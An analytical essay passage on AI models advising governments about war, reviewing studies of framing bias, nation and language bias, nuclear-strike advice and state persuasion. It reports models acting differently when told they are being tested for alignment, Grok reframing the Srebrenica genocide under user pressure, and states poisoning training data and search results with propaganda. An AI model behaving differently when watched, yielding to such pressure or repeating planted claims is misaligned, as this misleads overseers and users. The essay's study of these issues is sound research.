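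When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all the sets, four of the five models produced clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Human participants in an earlier study mostly agreed. But a government would ask about one war, in one form of words, and the averages may hide how a model would answer that question, even though they make the models appear to share a stable, human-like morality.

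### Testing an adviser without an answer key

Testers can find some faults in an adviser's moral judgement even when nobody agrees on the right verdict. The simplest way is to ask the same question in different words. "Is this war justified?" and "Is this war unjustified?" can't both have the answer "no". Suppose an adviser says "no" to both for 30 wars out of 100. At least 30 of its 200 answers, or 15 percent, must then be wrong, whatever the correct moral standards are.

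Models have done badly on questions of this kind. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, with 490 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" without changing the choice itself. Every model except GPT-4o leaned towards "no" under both wordings. People's answers stayed relatively stable, and the same contrast between models and people appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

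The bias towards answering "no" is more serious than the bias towards inaction. Someone who thinks that killing is much worse than failing to save should often favour inaction, so that tendency may be a moral view and not a mistake. But nobody can defend letting the verdict depend on which answer is called "no". An adviser with this habit would tend to oppose a strike if ministers asked "Should we attack?" and to support it if they asked "Should we hold back?" Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' moral answers. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the test is easy enough to run on any system before a cabinet relies on it.

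Another test is to swap the parties. If an adviser approves when country A strikes country B's massed troops, it should also approve when B strikes A's massed troops in the same circumstances. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which they varied characteristics such as race and sex in four dilemmas, and found significant biases in all nine models they tested.

The swap is harder with real countries because their names carry relevant information. An adviser may reasonably be more suspicious of a state that has invaded three neighbours than of one that has invaded none. Neuman suggests inventing groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and stating everything relevant about them. Testers could describe a war between these groups, then substitute the names of real countries without changing the stated facts. If the model's verdict changed, they could ask it which further fact about those countries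 had changed the verdict, and check whether that fact was true.

The last test is to change one detail of the briefing at a time. The verdict should be able to change when the expected number of civilian deaths rises tenfold, but not when the briefing uses a different font or mentions the defence minister's divorce. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that irrelevant details changed how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but had little effect on the content of their lists. Zhu and Lazar, however, cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Both results could be right, since a model can list the same considerations twice and still reach different verdicts.

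This test requires some agreement about which facts are relevant. An adviser that approved any war the attacker would win would give the same verdict however ministers worded the question, and would treat both countries alike if they changed places. The testers could fail it only by saying that strength alone doesn't justify a war. Almost everyone would accept that, but far fewer would agree on whether a territorial grievance from 1833 should affect the verdict.

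## What shapes a language model's verdict on going to war?

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a scenario independently to measure how much each one changes the answer. Researchers developed the method for surveys of people, but it works even better on a language model, which can answer the same question a hundred times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results.

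### How much does the reason for war matter?

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to play the leader of a nuclear-armed power in five scenarios and rate its willingness to order an attack from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The scenarios resemble real or feared wars of this century but do not name the countries. GPT-4o mini is a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

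| Scenario | Resembles | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Topple a regime that may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction | Iraq, 2003 | 32.7 |
| Bomb a government that is about to assault a rebellious city | Libya, 2011 | 35.5 |
| Seize the capital of a neighbour that is moving towards a rival alliance | Ukraine, 2022 | 32.7 |
| Seize a self-governing island that the leader's country claims | China attacking Taiwan | 30.4 |
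| Defend such an island from invasion, at its request | United States defending Taiwan | 43.4 |

On average, the model supported conquering a neighbour over its choice of allies exactly as much as it supported disarming a state suspected of building banned weapons, though these are very different reasons for war.

Chupilkin also varied seven circumstances, each with a high and a low setting, which made 128 versions of each scenario. The experiment collected 100 answers to each version, 64,000 in total.

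| Circumstance | Low setting | High setting | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Own soldiers killed in the first month | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Foreign civilians killed in the first month | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
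| Window of opportunity | Open for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Most people would see a large moral difference between invading an island and defending it, yet in the two island scenarios that difference moved the model's average score by only 13 points, about half as much as domestic support did. The published averages imply that the model would score a popular, winnable conquest of the island at over 50 and an unpopular, probably hopeless defence of it at about 20. A poor chance of winning is a legitimate reason not to fight. But popularity is not one of the six standards for going to war, although it may bear on whether a government has the authority to start one.

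Chupilkin finds it concerning that the model gave civilian deaths the least weight. This result is less worrying than it seems, because the high setting for civilian deaths could be as little as twice the low one, while the high setting for soldiers' deaths was at least ten times the low one. Civilian deaths might have mattered most if the experiment had compared 500 with 500,000.

In the Ukraine-like scenario, willingness to attack averaged 2.1 for GPT-4o, 17.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 26.5 for Claude 3 Haiku and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.7 for GPT-4o mini. Domestic support raised every model's score, which fits Chupilkin's description of the models' reasons as remarkably consistent. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell as the odds of victory improved, and that model responded most to a closing window of opportunity.

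### One added sentence

More recently, Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 current models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. The prompt gave five forecasts (the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost), each described only as "low" or "high". Every model answered all 32 resulting versions ten times.

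The average willingness was 20.7 out of 100. Success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims for the other three.

Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". (Alignment means that an AI system acts as people want it to.) All 20 models became less willing to start the war, and the average fell to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Civilian victims were now the largest factor for 12 models, and success was the largest for the other eight. In total, the experiment collected 12,800 answers.

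It would be natural to conclude that the models cared more about civilians when they were being watched, but the results mostly don't support that. Scores varied much less with the added sentence, so Chupilkin measured the size of each effect against the spread of the model's own scores:

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
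| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The small rise in civilian victims' influence could easily be chance. They ranked as the most influential factor mainly because success lost so much influence. Soldiers' deaths also lost influence, which greater concern for human life would not easily explain. Civilian victims gained relative weight in 12 models and lost it in eight.

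The models may have become less willing simply because the added sentence mentions human values and they took it as an instruction to apply them, much as a civil servant would write a different memo if the minister asked for the ethical side. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, and notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of the words "tested", "alignment" and "human values". Adding a sentence about a test of strategic skill instead would help to separate them. But this explanation is not very reassuring for a cabinet, because a cabinet is unlikely to mention human values when it asks about a war.

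### Willing to fight, or right to fight?

The prompt said the war's aim was to compel a change in the other government's policy, which most accounts of just cause reject as a reason for war. A better chance of success doesn't make a war without a just cause any more justified. It only makes the attacker more likely to get something it had no right to take by force. Hurka, for example, counts only the benefits that belong to a war's just causes, so on his account success here would not help justify the war. A model that required a just cause would have scored all 32 versions close to zero. But willingness rose with the probability of success, which suggests that the models did not treat just cause as a requirement.

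This inference goes beyond anything Chupilkin claims. The prompt doesn't specify which policy the war was meant to change, so a model could have imagined a government that was massacring its own people. More importantly, Chupilkin asked the models how willing they were to order the war, not whether the war would be just. Real leaders care a great deal about winning and about public opinion, and a model playing a leader may have answered as it expected a leader to, whether or not it thought the war was just. The same objection applies to the 2025 experiment.

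Researchers could settle this easily by giving models the same 32 versions and asking, in separate conversations, "How willing are you to order this war?" and "Would this war be justified?" If a model answered 60 to the first question and 5 to the second, its answers would distinguish an attractive war from a just one, and the main risk would be that a cabinet asked the wrong question. If both answers rose with the odds of victory, the model's judgments about justification would themselves be flawed.

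### Does it matter who made the model?

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of models on foreign policy. It comes from the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The test uses 400 scenarios written by experts. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to send troops to occupy the disputed area. The researchers put different countries into the scenarios to create more than 66,000 questions for seven models from 2024.

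Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences between models in the other areas tested (cooperation, intervention and alliances) could have been due to chance. Recommendations also depended on the options offered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not to use it, but usually recommended threatening force when that was also an option. A cabinet that offers an AI only "strike" and "don't strike" might therefore get a more warlike answer than one that adds a third option, such as threatening to strike.

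Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found larger differences in how models fight. This is a separate question from whether to start a war, but it is a useful measure of how much harm a model will accept. In each of 90 simulations, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, including attacks on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

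| Model | Civilian targets attacked per simulation | Simulations with at least one such attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one in six |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one in three |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two in three |

Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That is reasonable, although Gemini and Llama are the only pair of models whose numbers of attacks differ by clearly more than chance would explain.

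Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers, so such results do not reliably rank developers. In the CSIS benchmark, Meta's small Llama 3.1 model chose force at a 26 percent higher rate than the larger version. In Chupilkin's 2025 experiment, OpenAI's two models scored 2.1 and 32.7, a gap that covers most of the range across the five models. Chupilkin suggests that GPT-4o scored so low because OpenAI had built in stricter restrictions. But OpenAI released the two models within about two months of each other, so its general policies are unlikely to explain the gap.

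OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are published rules for how the models should behave, and both call for balance on contested political questions. Someone still has to decide which questions about war are contested, and that is the hardest decision. A balanced answer should present both sides on whether Azerbaijan could lawfully retake Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, because good lawyers disagree, but not on whether a massacre took place if the evidence is overwhelming.

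Users can exploit this. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) describes a user who asked xAI's model Grok 4 to rewrite a summary of the Srebrenica genocide in more neutral language and present it as an open question. Grok changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the word "genocide" to a later section, as one interpretation among others. Two international courts have ruled that the killings were genocide. Across all the models tested, pressure from the user was the main trigger of such failures. A minister who had already decided on war could press a model in the same way, perhaps without noticing, by asking it to be "more objective" each time it raised an objection.

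### Does it matter which country is asking?

In the CSIS benchmark, language models advised different countries on the same kinds of questions. When the choice was between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were much the same when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared, so the choice of scenarios doesn't explain the difference between countries.

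This difference between countries has several possible explanations. The models may assume that democracies use force well, or may have learned from their training text that the United States often uses it. They may also advise more cautiously when the same text describes a state as an aggressor. Jensen and colleagues think a country's type of government may matter but draw no firm conclusion. Whether the country asking is Britain does not change how threatening its neighbour's troops are. Unless the difference rests on some fact about the case, any of these explanations is a problem for a government that wants to know whether its own cause is just.

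However, it isn't always clear what counts as bias. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish between failing to treat countries equally and describing their behaviour inaccurately. They prefer the second meaning for international relations, since countries do behave differently from one another, and they measure it using UN Security Council voting records.

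In one test, researchers asked four models to vote as each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, then compared the answers with the real votes. The models' votes for the Western members were more supportive of the resolutions than the real ones. Across the study's five tests, the models leaned in favour of the United States, Britain and France and against China and Russia. One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

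In a less convincing test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which one. The models mostly named Russia. A well-informed diplomat would probably guess the same, since Russia and the Soviet Union have cast more vetoes than any other member. The voting test is better evidence because its questions had correct answers. Mistakes like those in the voting test could affect a verdict on war, because a model that misjudges how cooperative a government has been may also misjudge whether diplomacy has failed and war is the last resort.

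Removing countries' names may help. Drinkall used fictional countries and varied only whether the crisis took place in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The region had no detectable effect on attacks on civilian targets, but it had some effect on attacks on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations. Gemini 2.5 attacked these about 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Each model played only ten simulations per region, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on civilian targets. Removing names also doesn't fill gaps in the models' knowledge, such as those behind their poor forecasts for countries that the English-language press seldom covers.

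### The same question in another language

People in different countries may get different answers to the same question. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) presented 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages, to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Half of the statements were pro-Russian and half were pro-Ukrainian. One pair dealt directly with justification: that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Ukraine was justified in seeking NATO membership to protect itself.

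The score is the models' average agreement with the Russian statements minus their agreement with the Ukrainian ones, so it runs from −100 (entirely on Ukraine's side) to 100 (entirely on Russia's).

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, which is not a bias in itself, since Ukraine may well have the better case. But their scores in Ukrainian and Russian differed by 25 points. The justice of the war can't depend on the language of the question, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong.

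The models sided less with Ukraine in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favourably, and of countries that have given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies. Chupilkin suggests that each side's messages spread through the text in a language and then into the models trained on it, but did not trace any messages through the training data. The models may also understand Sango badly and give vaguer answers in it, which would bring its score closer to zero without any propaganda. Poor understanding can't explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because the models were trained on plenty of text in both languages.

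Reference works could also shape a model's verdict. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) examines how Wikipedia's language editions describe wars, including how much power and agency they attribute to the side their readers are likely to identify with. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so a model could pick up these differences from articles that weren't meant as propaganda.

The language of a question can change a model's factual answers as well as its opinions. Chupilkin cites a 2025 study by Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel, who asked ChatGPT about deaths in armed conflicts, using Arabic and Hebrew for one conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for another. They tested an old version, GPT-3.5, which gave estimates about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people under attack. A cabinet that asks in its own language whether its last air strikes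 were proportionate might therefore start with too low a death toll.

The largest effects come from a study of nuclear weapons. In Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a fictional country that had nuclear weapons and could destroy its rival, which had none, without any risk of retaliation. Each model had to choose the last move of a board game, and the prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win. It didn't mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so the strike was needless. These are the percentages of answers, out of about 30 for each model and language, that launched it anyway:

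| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

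The high figures at the bottom aren't very alarming, because launching was always the safest way to win, and a model that treats the task as a game will play to win, as most people do at chess. It matters more that Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro gave very different advice in different languages. Moral restraint also didn't increase steadily with ability. Sonnet launched most often of the three Claude models, although it is more capable than Haiku and less capable than Opus.

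Touchent then tested whether the effect came from the language of the question or the language in which Claude Sonnet reasoned. When the question was in English, the model launched in 93 percent of answers if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese question and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent, so the language of reasoning mattered more. Oddly, just telling the model to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. An official might add such an instruction simply to keep good records.

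When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent connects this to Japan's memory of the atomic bombings and to Japanese words for their victims. This may be part of the explanation, but none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and Claude Sonnet's needless strikes also fell to zero in French.

A government can't be sure of avoiding these problems by adapting a model to its own language and culture. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four freely available models, all built on Google's Gemma 3, on ten disputed claims from the war in Ukraine, including Russian denials of the killings at Bucha. When they asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the Russian claims least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly. Four models are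 too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a model adapted for a country's users doesn't necessarily share that country's point of view.

### What do states require of models?

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or encourages separatism. If a chatbot told Chinese users that Taiwan would have a just cause to resist an invasion, the company behind it could plausibly be breaking these rules, however good the chatbot's reasoning was.

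The United States has a weaker requirement that applies to the government's own purchases. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Officials have to decide what neutrality means. If a model judged that a war the president wanted was unjustified, an official could call that verdict either truthful or ideological.

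The effect of such rules on a model's verdicts on war is hard to measure, because Chinese and American models also differ in training text, size and their developers' choices. Qwen3-30B's lean against China in the Security Council tests suggests that the rules don't make every Chinese model favour the government. One reason may be that the Measures cover services offered to the public in China, while anyone abroad can download and run Qwen.

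States can also influence models without regulating them. Chupilkin's study of languages cites research published in *Nature* in 2026, which found text from media coordinated by the Chinese state in training datasets and showed that further training on it could shift a model's answers. This could affect models made anywhere. (Planting false text specifically for models to read is a further problem.)

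### Aren't human advisers biased too?

Defenders of AI advice can reply that human advisers have the same faults. Generals overrate what force can achieve, diplomats sympathise with the countries they have lived in, and the language in which people read the news influences their views. None of the experiments on willingness to start a war asked people the same questions, so they can't show that models are more biased than the advisers they would assist. A group of ministers might, like the models, respond more strongly to victory and popularity than to foreign deaths.

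The defenders also argue, with good reason, that a model is easier to test than a general. A general asked about 32 versions of the same war, ten times each, would remember the earlier answers and work out what the test is for. Testers can put all these questions to a model in an afternoon, without it remembering its earlier answers. They can also change the country's name or the language and measure how the answers change. If they find that a model favours Britain, a government can replace the model, remove the names or at least allow for the bias.

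But an audit is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards, and the effect of Chupilkin's added sentence shows that it may not. An auditor who mentioned a test of human values would have recorded an average willingness of 7.3, while a cabinet that asked the same question without mentioning one would have been advised by a model that averaged 20.7. Auditors should therefore also ask in the words officials use, without mentioning a test. They should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, since, as Chupilkin points out, companies can alter their online models without telling anyone.

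An auditor also needs to know which differences are faults. Everyone can agree that a model should give the same verdict in Ukrainian and Russian. It is much harder to say what score it should give, or how much weight it should put on 10,000 foreign deaths.

Biases that many models share are the most serious difficulty. A cabinet can balance a hawkish general with a cautious diplomat, and it usually knows which is which. It might try to do the same by consulting several models. Suppose three models each misjudge one war in five. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time, and all three will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If they share a bias and misjudge the same wars, all three will be wrong 20 percent of the time, and their agreement will make the cabinet more confident but no more likely to be right than if it had consulted one model.

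Models seem to share many of their biases. In Chupilkin's study of Ukraine, GPT, Claude and Gemini ranked countries in fairly similar orders, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76 (1 would mean identical orders). Success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models asked about starting a war, and the four models in the Security Council tests leaned the same way although they came from three countries. This is unsurprising because developers train their models on much of the same text. A government that wants an independent second opinion would do better to ask people who learned about the war from other sources, especially people in the country it is thinking of attacking.

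## What can an AI conclude when a state chooses what it sees?

An AI that advises a government on war will get much of its evidence from that government, which may already want the war. The government can influence the verdict without lying, by choosing which sites to photograph, which defectors to interview and which reports to pass on. A perfect reasoner would take this selection into account, but that isn't always enough to reach the right verdict.

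### How to persuade a perfect reasoner

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how a prosecutor who always wants a conviction can influence a perfectly rational judge without lying. To apply their numbers to war, suppose that the kind of threat a state alleges is real 30 percent of the time, and that the AI endorses war if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is at least 50 percent. Without further evidence, the AI would never endorse war.

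The state wants war whether or not the threat is real. It sets up an inquiry that always reports a real threat but also reports 3 in 7 unreal ones, perhaps by counting every factory that could make chemical weapons as one that does. It tells the AI exactly how the inquiry works and passes on every result honestly. In 100 such cases, this happens:

| | Inquiry reports a threat | Inquiry reports no threat |
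|---|---|---|
| Threat is real | 30 | 0 |
| Threat is unreal | 30 | 40 |
| AI's estimate | 50% | 0% |

The AI endorses war in 60 cases, but the threat is real in only 30 of them. It takes into account that the state designed the inquiry to produce this result. If it ignored the reports instead, its estimate of the chance of a real threat would stay at 30 percent, so it would never endorse war and miss all 30 real threats.

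Meanwhile, the AI's forecasts look excellent. They are perfectly calibrated, because half the threats it rates at 50 percent are real and none of those it rates at zero are. Its average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.15, compared with 0.21 if it had no inquiry and always said 30 percent. A government that looked only at this forecasting record would think the inquiry had improved the AI.

The trick works because good reasoning requires only that the AI's estimates average out at the original 30 percent. They do if the estimate is 50 percent in 60 cases out of 100 and zero in the other 40. The state raises the estimate just enough to produce a war in the 60 cases, and lets it fall to zero in the 40 where the AI would have opposed war anyway.

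How many mistaken wars the state can get depends on the AI's threshold, which is partly a moral choice. If the threshold is t, the state can win an endorsement in 0.3/t of cases:

| How bad a mistaken war is, compared with failing to defend | Threshold | Wars endorsed in 100 cases | Mistaken wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | 90 | 60 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Four times as bad | 80% | About 38 | About 8 |
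| Ten times as bad | 91% | 33 | 3 |

An AI that demands strong evidence is therefore much harder to exploit, and a cabinet that doubts its own intelligence agencies has a reason to set the threshold high. But a high threshold may also cause the AI to miss real threats when evidence is honestly presented but incomplete.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the persuader can't distort or hide a result once it is known, but governments often can. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers official reports that a leader sometimes dictates, without the audience knowing which ones. Suppose the state secretly overrules half of its inquiries and makes them report a threat, while the other half are fully accurate. A report of a threat then leaves the AI only 46 percent confident that the threat is real, so it never endorses war. The state would do better if it were known to leave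 its inquiries alone.

But the AI has to know how often the state interferes. If it thinks the state overrules one inquiry in ten when the state actually overrules half, it will put the chance of a threat at 81 percent instead of 46. Skill at calculating probabilities can't correct this mistake, because the AI is wrong about the government that supplies its evidence.

### Should the AI treat silence as bad news?

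In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued more hopefully that a sceptical audience can force everyone with a decent case to reveal it by assuming that anyone who stays silent has something to hide. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes this "unraveling" for companies and investors.

Suppose a state has a file of evidence that puts the chance of a threat at 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, all equally likely. If the state shows the AI nothing, the AI might start from the average, 50 percent. A state with an 80 percent file would then show it to raise the estimate, so silence would mean one of the other three files, which average 40 percent. A state with a 60 percent file would now show that too, and the average would fall to 30. A state with a 40 percent file would then do the same, so a state that shows nothing must have the 20 percent file. The AI can therefore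 work out the file's figure whether or not the state shows it, without having to trust the state.

The argument assumes that the state can't fake the file and that the AI knows the file exists. Faking is a serious problem, but secrecy would defeat the argument even if every document were genuine. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. This work led to a model, which Smith teaches alongside unravelling in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, where the audience can't be sure that the manager has any information to disclose.

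Suppose the state in the example has only a 50 percent chance of having a file. When it says nothing, the AI can't tell withheld evidence from evidence that never existed. States with 60 or 80 percent files will show them, while those with 20 or 40 percent files will keep quiet and pass for states without one. The AI's estimate after silence is about 43 percent. That is the best estimate it can make, but it is more than twice the true figure when the state is hiding a 20 percent file.

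A state may also stay silent about its evidence for a third reason, to protect its sources. The evidence may be excellent, but publishing it would expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. American agencies had such evidence when they warned their allies about Russia in 2021. An AI that always treated silence as a sign of weak evidence would dismiss some of the best-founded warnings.

### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

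On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and defectors' claims to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. An AI that read only his presentation might reasonably have concluded that the weapons existed.

But UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council on 14 February that they had found no such weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He added that the movement of munitions in one pair of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. In March, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic.

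The more likely the inspectors were to find any weapons Iraq had, the more their failure should have lowered an AI's estimate that it had them. Suppose the AI put the chance of weapons at 80 percent after Powell's evidence. If the inspectors had a 70 percent chance of finding real weapons, their failure should have lowered the estimate to 55 percent. If they had a 90 percent chance, it should have fallen to 29 percent. Blix wanted months more to work, but the invasion began before he got them.

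American officials also made a mistake that the disclosure argument encourages. When Iraq couldn't prove that it had destroyed all the chemical and biological weapons it had made before 1991, they took this as a sign that it still had them. Iraq had in fact secretly destroyed much of the stock and kept few records.

In 2022, American officials correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they again asked sceptical allies and the public to take much on trust. On 3 February, the State Department spokesman Ned Price said that Russia was planning to film a faked Ukrainian attack as a pretext. When a reporter asked for the evidence, Price replied that he had just given it. The invasion confirmed the main warning but didn't prove that this plan existed.

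American officials were wrong about Iraq and right about Ukraine, so an AI couldn't have told the true claim from the false one by always believing them, never believing them, or discounting all their claims by the same amount. It would have been more useful to ask what people outside the government's control had found. In Iraq, inspectors had looked for the weapons and not found them. Around Ukraine, private companies' satellite photographs confirmed that the Russian troops were there.

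However, this rule fits the second case only partly, and it is easy to find a rule that fits two famous cases. French and German officials knew about the troops and still doubted that Putin would use them. Russia was also choosing what outsiders saw. On 15 February 2022, it announced that some of its troops were returning to base. Two of the models tested before the war with Iran gave considerable weight to reports of progress at the talks, so an AI like them might have judged an invasion less likely after that announcement.

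### Can a state plant evidence for models to find?

States can also put material online to influence AI systems they don't control. A model may learn from it in training or find it later when it searches the web.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of how often ten chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda ("truth"), a Russian network of websites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots did so 33 percent of the time, and that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network had spread. Spreading false claims online so that chatbots will repeat them is called "LLM grooming".

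Another test a month later found a much smaller problem. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim. About 8 percent cited a Pravda site, but only four answers used such a link to support a false claim.

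Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording them to get past the chatbots' filters, and for counting as failures some answers that had flagged a claim as false. They think the real problem is data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to very specific questions, where there was little else to find. Their own test was small, though, and they can't rule out other explanations.

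Newer tests give results all over the range, mainly because they ask about different things:

| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 Russian claims, some widely debunked | 5% supported them |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 stories from an outlet under EU sanctions | 16.6% could help to spread them |
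| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated them, often with a warning |

Demos, a British think tank, tested models from five companies. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian summary of Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), reports that 52 percent of the answers rejected false claims. OpenAI replied that its tested model was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

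The last test in the table is the most relevant to war. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large answered questions such as whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia had not, but its state media claimed that it had, and hardly anyone else had written about the village. Asked eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude repeated the claim but added that all its sources were Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation.

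Overall, Mistral presented a contested claim as true in about a third of its answers and Claude in about a fifth. These rates are high because GDI chose subjects without good coverage. But many subjects lack good coverage in the first hours of a crisis. If a government claims that its neighbour has shelled a remote border post, the government's statement may be the only account, and an AI may have to judge whether there has been an armed attack before any journalist arrives.

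Data voids don't fully explain why AI assistants cite hostile states' sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of their answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of these citations. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and these appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as linked to a state. Ordinary state media that search engines rank highly may therefore matter more than the secret Pravda network, which gets most of the attention.

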